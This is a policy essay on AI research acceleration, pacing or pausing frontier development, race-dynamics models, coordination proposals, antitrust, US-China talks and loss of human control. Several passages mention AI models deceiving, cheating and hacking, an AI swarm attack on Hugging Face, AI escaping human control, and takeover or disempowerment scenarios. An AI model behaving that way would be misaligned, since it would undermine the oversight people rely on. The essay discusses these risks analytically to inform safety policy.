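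The models' final scores, which don't account for how much computing the models used, show no such acceleration and have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two results are compatible because progress on a problem usually slows as the solution improves, so a small lead in quality can look like a large lead in speed. For example, if each doubling of computing time adds a tenth of the expert's final score, a model that finishes only 10% above the expert will have matched the expert in half the time.

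The models also succeeded without inventing new components. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and it found none with a component missing from the existing literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either. When the researchers hid the scoring rule, which is often unknown in real research, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but they tested this on only four problems, too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The strongest experts repeated experiments to check whether an improvement was due to chance, but one recent model rarely did.

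There are signs of acceleration inside the companies too. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate depends on confidential evidence, much of which METR admits could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. OpenAI has published its data. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

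A faster fall in loss doesn't by itself show how much of the work AI did. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Better methods seem to matter more than bigger training runs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders' estimates were typically too high. If better methods do matter more, AI that speeds up research will speed up the growth of capabilities fairly directly, and a government that limited only the size of training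 runs would miss much of the progress.

### What could slow AI research down

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

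Doubling the labour alone raises the speed by 46%, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them. When he counts that extra compute separately, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with 80% in METR's estimate. He concludes that limits on research compute would be a good way to slow AI down.

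Even so, under the formula, a hundredfold increase in labour would make progress about 13 times as fast without more computers. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a stricter bottleneck. If half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and nothing can replace that work, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output.

Choosing what to study may be one such bottleneck, and TasteVal does not test it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

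Data may also limit how much AI can speed up AI progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI that is good at improving designs could therefore be working on the smaller source of progress, unless it also becomes good at finding and making data.

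Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods help only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this would slow self-improving AI only slightly, given how companies probably measure their progress.

Genewein and colleagues expect that some limit would eventually turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve. If AI's abilities doubled in a year and each later doubling took 20% less time than the one before, for example, an infinite number of doublings would fit into five years. Growth would have to slow before then, but nobody knows when. METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

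Any bottleneck may slow safety research more than the research that makes AI more capable. In Anthropic's TASTE test, models compare 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers agree with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If AI made capability research four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, developers would understand each new system less well than the last.

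### What people could do with more time

Outside evaluators are already struggling to keep up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this conclusion on 5 November. By then, at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, the best models' research taste would have more than doubled.

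More time helps only if people have a use for it. Amodei thinks they had no use for it in 2023, when others first proposed a pause. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive, cheat or hack much, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do all of this, and he calls them an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

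He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. He also worries that they will need the results soon. After the attack on Hugging Face, he estimated that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. His plan for gaining time would slow the growth of capabilities without stopping training, and would eventually involve rival governments.

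The attack supports his claim that current models are worth studying, since no model from 2023 could have given investigators anything like it. But his objection to an early pause applies mainly to alignment research. Legislatures and treaty negotiators could have used a pause in 2023, because their work takes years and depends much less on having a powerful model to examine.

His argument also doesn't show when to stop waiting for better models to study. Next year's models will probably be more informative than this year's, and more dangerous. If METR's central estimate is right, halving the speed of progress would only restore the pace of 2024 and most of 2025.

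### Building the brakes

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a more general case for restraint. Safety research takes time even when AI does most of it, and developers who run out of time at any stage may not get another chance. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would already be holding back a good deal. He finds the case strongest for "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence of danger appears. Someone who thinks today's models are safe could support this too.

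Governments could enforce restraint by controlling advanced chips, but research on algorithms is much harder to monitor, and better algorithms let any computing power outside the agreement do more. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a secret project with 1% of the computing power it needs to build a dangerous system would be able to build one in a little over four years. At sixfold a year, the upper end of the range that Genewein and colleagues report, it would take about two and a half years. Slowing the improvement to 1.5-fold a year would extend that to about 11 years.

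A halt, which Carlsmith calls *red-lighting*, is also simpler than *green-lighting*, in which an institution decides when it is safe to take the next step. International inspectors might need to learn how a system works before they could approve it, so the participating countries would have to share valuable secrets. Governments could begin with a halt and design the approval process later, but if some AI development continued despite the halt, they might need that process very soon.

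Carlsmith also expects that some kinds of restraint would do more harm than good. They could concentrate power and give authoritarian states an advantage. A clumsy attempt could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

Restraint might also create an *overhang*, a stock of unused progress that reaches society all at once when the restraint ends. If governments banned large training runs for two years, but investment kept growing and chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues use, the first run after the ban could use about 127 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. A limit that rose a little every few months would avoid most of that jump. Carlsmith still thinks people should try hard to make restraint possible.

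### The deaths that delay would allow

About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing surgery is also dangerous, and waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only if the patient is likely to survive the wait.

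In his simplest case, people can launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and since very few 20-year-olds die in any given year, people live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

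which is true for any risk below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much medicine improves. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, it would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. They face a constant chance of dying each year until a successful launch. With an average of 40 years left, 2.5% of them die during each year of waiting. If the risk from launching is 20%, four-fifths of those who die waiting would have survived an immediate launch, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about two percentage points. The table applies these assumptions to a risk that falls by a fixed proportion each year.

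| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Bostrom likewise finds that the best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. If people care less about the distant future, they should usually wait longer, because the centuries of extra life that superintelligence could bring count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, they should wait less.

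A rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. It would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The real rate for people now alive will rise as they age, so the model is more accurate for long waits. At 0.75%, the table's 2.6-year delay becomes more than four years. Fewer people would also die during the wait if ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, began to extend people's lives.

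The larger limitation is that the model counts only the interests of people alive today. In a note on his online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he left out other important factors, including an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. When future generations count as well, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, and he cites his earlier work showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Two people who agree about every probability in the table could therefore disagree by centuries about when to launch.

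The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient chooses the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would choose for billions of people. Häggström, who is 58 and thinks AI may kill him before he is 65, calls the paper's case for speed "abhorrent".

For many parameter values in Bostrom's model, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This fits Amodei's view that time is most useful once there are capable models to study. But a fast approach leaves less time to prepare for the pause, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. For example, if only the most careful developer stops, its rivals can catch up.

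The developer would also have to recognise when it had reached the point to pause. Anthropic may have passed its own early-warning threshold without recognising it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee their actions and how companies divide their computing power. These figures could help people decide when to pause if companies reported them often enough and governments had already prepared a way to act on them.

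## Can developers and governments coordinate on a safe route?

A developer that knows when to pause still has to worry about what its rivals will do. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI development might have to slow so that society could prepare for new capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. How people might escape it depends on why the companies are racing.

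### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

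A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*, or how much it minds losing to a team that builds the AI safely. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It therefore compares two payoffs:

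- Overtaking is worth almost s − D.
- Losing is worth s(1 − e).

Losing is at least as good as overtaking if s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1, without giving a rival a reason to overtake.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 without giving the rival a reason to undercut it. The rival would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2 to win, and winning at that level would be worth slightly less than losing, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, while losing would be worth only 0.3.

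If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a lead of D has probability density 2(1 − D), so small leads are more common than large ones. The leader takes risks only when its lead is smaller than e. The chance of disaster is therefore

P(disaster) = ∫₀ᵉ 2(1 − D)(1 − D/e) dD = e − e²/3

Armstrong and his co-authors derive a formula for any number of teams, and it gives the same result for two teams. They also work out what happens when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

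| Enmity | Two teams, capabilities public | Five teams, capabilities public | Two teams, capabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 22% | 0% |

When two teams race to build advanced AI, the risk of disaster approaches 0 as the enmity between them does, because a team that doesn't mind losing to its rival has no reason to cut its precautions. Both teams consider a disaster at least as bad as any other outcome, so the danger comes from how much they care about who wins.

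People who disagree about who should lead in AI partly disagree about which outcomes are good. Anthropic, for example, holds that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead. Someone who expects a dictatorship to use a perfectly safe superintelligence to make itself permanent will put e close to 1 because of that end state. This supports the view that specifying a good outcome and reaching it are not separate problems.

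Money can also create enmity between people who want the same future. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Rivals can therefore reduce enmity without agreeing on goals. If the winner had to share the gains, the others would have less to lose by falling behind. A leader that is 0.1 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.1 when enmity is 1, but 0.5 when enmity is 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

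The last column of the table is surprising because ignorance makes the race safer. A team that knows its rival is just ahead also knows that a small cut in safety will win the race, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether the same cut would change the result. But secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

These percentages aren't forecasts. The model has a single finish line, whereas AI companies release one system after another and can change their precautions each time. The result also depends on how much a team gains by taking fewer precautions. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, skill would matter more, and the risk for two teams with an enmity of 1 would fall from 67% to 42%.

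### Teams that want the same outcome

Teams that don't care who wins can still race if they judge risks differently. Suppose each of two teams believes the other would be only two-thirds as likely to succeed with the same precautions. Each team then values losing to a leader with safety s at only two-thirds of s, just as it would if enmity were one-third. If both teams are wrong about each other, the chance of disaster is about 30%.

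*AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's scenario about how countries could delay superintelligence, includes a guess about why the heads of the leading AI companies continue developing it despite the danger. Each may see himself as the lesser evil because he thinks he would use immense power more responsibly than his rivals.

Teams can also disagree about how dangerous it is to build superintelligence. Suppose several teams agree that nobody should build it until the risk of disaster is below 5%. The real risk is 20%, but each team has an independent 10% chance of underestimating it enough to go ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 19% with two teams, 41% with five and 65% with ten. This is called the *unilateralist's curse*, because the most optimistic team decides for everyone. The teams need to share evidence about the risk, or follow a rule that stops any of them from acting alone,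 since further agreement about goals wouldn't help.

Häggström and Amodei both want humanity to survive, but they disagree about the danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had first described Amodei's plan as slowing to about 50 km/h, when in his view the driver needs to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

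### When inspection is enough

How to stop a race depends on what each side would gain by cheating. Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 10, racing each other at 4 and slowing down alone at 1. If racing alone is worth 8, each company prefers to slow down as long as the other does, and will do so if it is more than 60% sure that the other will. Inspectors could provide that assurance. If racing alone is worth 12, a company will race even if it knows its rival has slowed down, so inspection has to come with a penalty for racing of more than 2.

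According to Fortune (2026), the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July wanted to be able to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The proposals that followed differ in how much they rely on inspection and on force.

### Amodei's three steps

In the first step of Amodei's September plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A company can take this step alone, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals.

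Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order.

In November, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that would make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a pause of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also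 delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström finds the 14-day wait in Anthropic's experiment hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models would come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the point where AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. So the law might achieve roughly what Amodei wants, but Anthropic's experiment would not. The law would gain less time if people and older models kept making progress during each wait.

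The plan relies most heavily on the democracies' lead, which would limit how long a delay could last. Amodei thinks companies could slow down together without giving up the American advantage, and he wants the United States to protect that advantage by continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips.

Export controls may also increase enmity, which would work against their purpose. In the race model, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival can maintain a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4. If export controls extended the lead to 0.3 but doubled enmity to 0.8, the leader could maintain only about 0.38. A larger lead therefore doesn't automatically make the leader safer, though nobody can measure enmity between countries this precisely.

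Objections to the plan mostly concern who is in charge. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should police itself, since a leading company has an obvious interest in the rules. Amodei partly answers this in his November proposals by asking for legislation. The Toda Peace Institute, responding to an earlier essay of his, objected that other countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules that a few advanced economies have written for them. It added that democracies weaken their claim to legitimacy when they exclude others from writing the rules.

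Embedded evaluation has also had an awkward start. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about the acceleration at Anthropic and say whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The race model shows why a company might reasonably keep its capabilities secret, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the difference.

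### OpenAI's unspecified limits

OpenAI wants companies to be required to pause when their models reach agreed levels of capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that competition should continue because it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, partly because they think even aligned AI could escape human control.

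In Constantin's summary, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

OpenAI wants to measure capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower scores. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on this and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone.

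A limit on perplexity would apply no matter how a company had improved its model's predictions, unlike a limit on computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who isn't sure that perplexity is the right measure but considers it much better than computing power alone.

Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. He notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stop pretraining at the limit and then keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data to make their scores comparable.

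OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Its proposal therefore depends on companies complying voluntarily. Yet OpenAI wants shared rules because careful companies would otherwise fall behind, and the same pressure would tempt companies to break a rule that nobody enforces.

The missing number also depends on values. OpenAI thinks society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Someone who values human control for its own sake might choose a permanently low limit, while someone who mainly wants cures for disease might raise it as soon as the risk seemed tolerable. Even with perfect measurements and honest companies, people would have to partly specify a good outcome before they could choose the number.

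### Plan A and scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy proposals fail a test it calls *scenario scrutiny*. The test is to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds. People who try this often find that their plan is less likely to work than it seemed, or has worse side effects.

OpenAI's proposal soon runs into a problem. Suppose two companies reach the first limit in the same month. One admits that it can't monitor its new model, while the other says it can and offers its own tests as proof. Someone must then judge those tests and, if they are inadequate, stop the second company. We can't work out what happens next without knowing who that would be.

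In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project tries to test its own recommendation, *Plan A*, through a scenario. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, so governments can see what companies are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The name, modelled on nuclear deterrence, suggests that each side could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal broke down.

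The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A and predicts what would happen if governments adopted it, but doesn't expect them to. It contrasts the plan with four alternatives, B, C, D and S, which represent the other main ways the United States could respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let dozens of companies catch up, giving up the safety of a large lead in order to spread power more widely. The project worries that even if a company aligned its AI, a tiny group of people, or a single person, might control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and that some of the options those systems offered would amount to taking over the world.

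The plan therefore depends above all on the agreement lasting. The race model gives a 92% chance of disaster with two dozen teams, public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5. That figure applies to teams that choose their own precautions, so it isn't an argument against an agreement that works. But if the agreement collapsed after everyone had caught up, many teams would be competing with tiny leads, and each would know exactly how close the others were.

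Threats to destroy computing power might not be enough to enforce such a deal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think a country might take that risk if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The threat would then be least believable early on, when a violation would be easiest to correct, and most believable in the middle of a crisis. Countries would also find it harder to agree on whether anyone had cheated than they do with missiles, because they can't count AI capabilities.

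Timing is another problem. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI that surpasses people within one to ten years. In its scenario, the deal comes in 2029, only just in time, but that would be too late if the shortest of those estimates is right.

A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If a plan has ten steps and each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is 11%. In practice, governments could often recover from a failed step, and vaguer plans have just as many steps, but nobody has written them down. The AI Futures Project asks critics to compare Plan A with the best existing alternatives instead of an ideal in which nobody faces hard choices. That is fair, but few of the alternatives are detailed enough to compare.

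### A worldwide halt

MIRI wants a worldwide halt, enforced by controlling advanced chips, because it predicts that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. When MIRI set out this view, it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

If everyone agreed with MIRI, a halt might need little enforcement. In the race model, a team that believes every project will end in disaster values both winning and losing at 0, so it has no reason to race, however much it dislikes its rivals. But a government that thinks a project has a 50% chance of success sees a large prize. Even people who take the danger seriously give very different figures. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity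 within 20 years, and on another occasion that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

MIRI's plan will work only if governments that doubt its forecast still accept strict controls, and if those controls can detect secret projects. Detecting them gets harder every year as algorithms improve.

Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a pause would deprive people of great benefits. The argument about authoritarian states applies mainly to a country that stops alone, which few supporters of a pause want. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. The remaining question, which Amodei's third step also raises, is whether countries could verify compliance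 with such a treaty.

Both plans therefore require developing ways to check what AI projects are doing, including those in other countries. The results could also influence which plan people choose. If evaluators found that companies could not make their models safe, Anthropic's promise to stop would bring Amodei close to MIRI's position. Fewer governments would accept a halt if evaluators found that safety methods were keeping up.

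### Antitrust law

Armstrong and his co-authors use their race model to recommend that rival teams cooperate more and sometimes merge. Antitrust law discourages some of this, because it exists largely to stop competitors from cooperating or merging at customers' expense. Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) that the law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested.

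American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, regardless of any benefits. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs benefits against harm to competition. An article in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, proposes new laws to protect responsible cooperation on safety. Even without such laws, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

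On 18 September, less than a week after rivals publicly supported Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

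Antitrust guidance might be enough to protect companies that want to share safety research. It would give less protection to companies that agreed to delay their products, because the delay would hurt customers. A law requiring every company to slow down would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

### Talks between the United States and China

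After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. It could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds or allow either to inspect the other's work.

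Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements.

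These vague commitments are still useful if each country fears the other more than it needs to. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with China, and to avoid provoking a race. But Trump has often described AI as a contest, and they quote him declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Chinese officials take such statements literally, they have a reason to start the race that American officials believe is already under way.

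Rendall and his co-authors also warn that a race could lead to war, because each side might expect the other to gain a decisive advantage. The danger is greatest over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Any agreement that relies on controlling chips would have to work in the place where the two countries are already most likely to fight.

### Bills before Congress

The US government has already stopped companies from offering particular models. Fortune reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier systems and allowing selected releases, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls.

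Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would give such powers a clearer legal basis. Transformer (2026) compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
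- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's November principles, and it addresses part of Karpf's objection because the evaluators would work for the government. It would also let the government set a pace without needing rival companies to agree on one. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it, so this requirement could miss recursive self-improvement.

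None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh notes, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

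## Would people keep control even if AI were aligned?

Even if every AI did what its users intended, people could lose control if governments and companies no longer needed them, or if a small group seized power using AI systems that obeyed it. People could also give up control on purpose, an idea that divided the AI industry in the autumn of 2026.

### Setting goals and achieving them

Most writers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer restrain an AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether people can still get what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or to "set and get goals", so a lottery winner wasn't in control of the draw. The goal must also take some effort, so nobody controls the sunrise, which happens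 whatever people do.

In their account, control has four requirements. A city that wants cleaner air can illustrate them:

- The city must be able to set the goal and to change it later.
- It needs a working *control loop*, which consists of instruments that measure pollution, someone who decides how to respond, and a way to act on the decision.
- It needs *requisite variety*, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Two inspectors can't supervise a thousand factories.
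- The goals of its departments must fit together. If the transport department cares only about fast traffic, it may undo the others' work.

Aligning AI helps mainly with the last requirement. The city's AI could follow every instruction while the city failed to meet the other three. In an example from Chin and colleagues, people swamp courts with fake evidence made with AI, and the courts lose control of their work without any AI gaining it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a breakdown of the control loop. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Harari's prediction that within 5, 10 or 20 years people won't understand finance, politics or science. They could still set goals but not be able to tell whether anyone had achieved them.

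Whether people keep control also depends on which decisions and which people we mean. Someone who lets a navigation system choose the roads still decides where to go. A company can fully control its business while the town around it can no longer decide anything important.

Some social theorists deny that anyone controls something as complicated as a society. If they are right, people have no control to lose. Chin and colleagues reply that people have control, even if it is imperfect, when they can observe how a society works and reliably steer it towards the results they want.

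### A state that no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this kind of control without an AI takeover or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people some protection even from rulers who don't care about them, because a ruler whose subjects are sick and hungry will soon run short of money and troops.

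AI removes that protection as it replaces people. Once AI can do a job better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in the job fall behind competitors that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments. As governments depend less on people, they lose less by neglecting them. People also have less influence as customers when they earn a smaller share of total income.

Each change can then speed up the others. Companies that earn most of the income can pay for lobbying and persuasive media. New laws make it easier to replace people, and the media make this seem normal.

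Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people have less and less influence compared with AI systems but may still live comfortably. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer get even what they need.

A government's budget shows how this could happen. Dean Ball heads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, which studies how free societies should adapt to AI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) writes that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people, who served as soldiers and officials and paid taxes. He thinks states may soon be able to raise their revenue from the output of data centres instead. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

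| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's work and spending | 900 | 150 |
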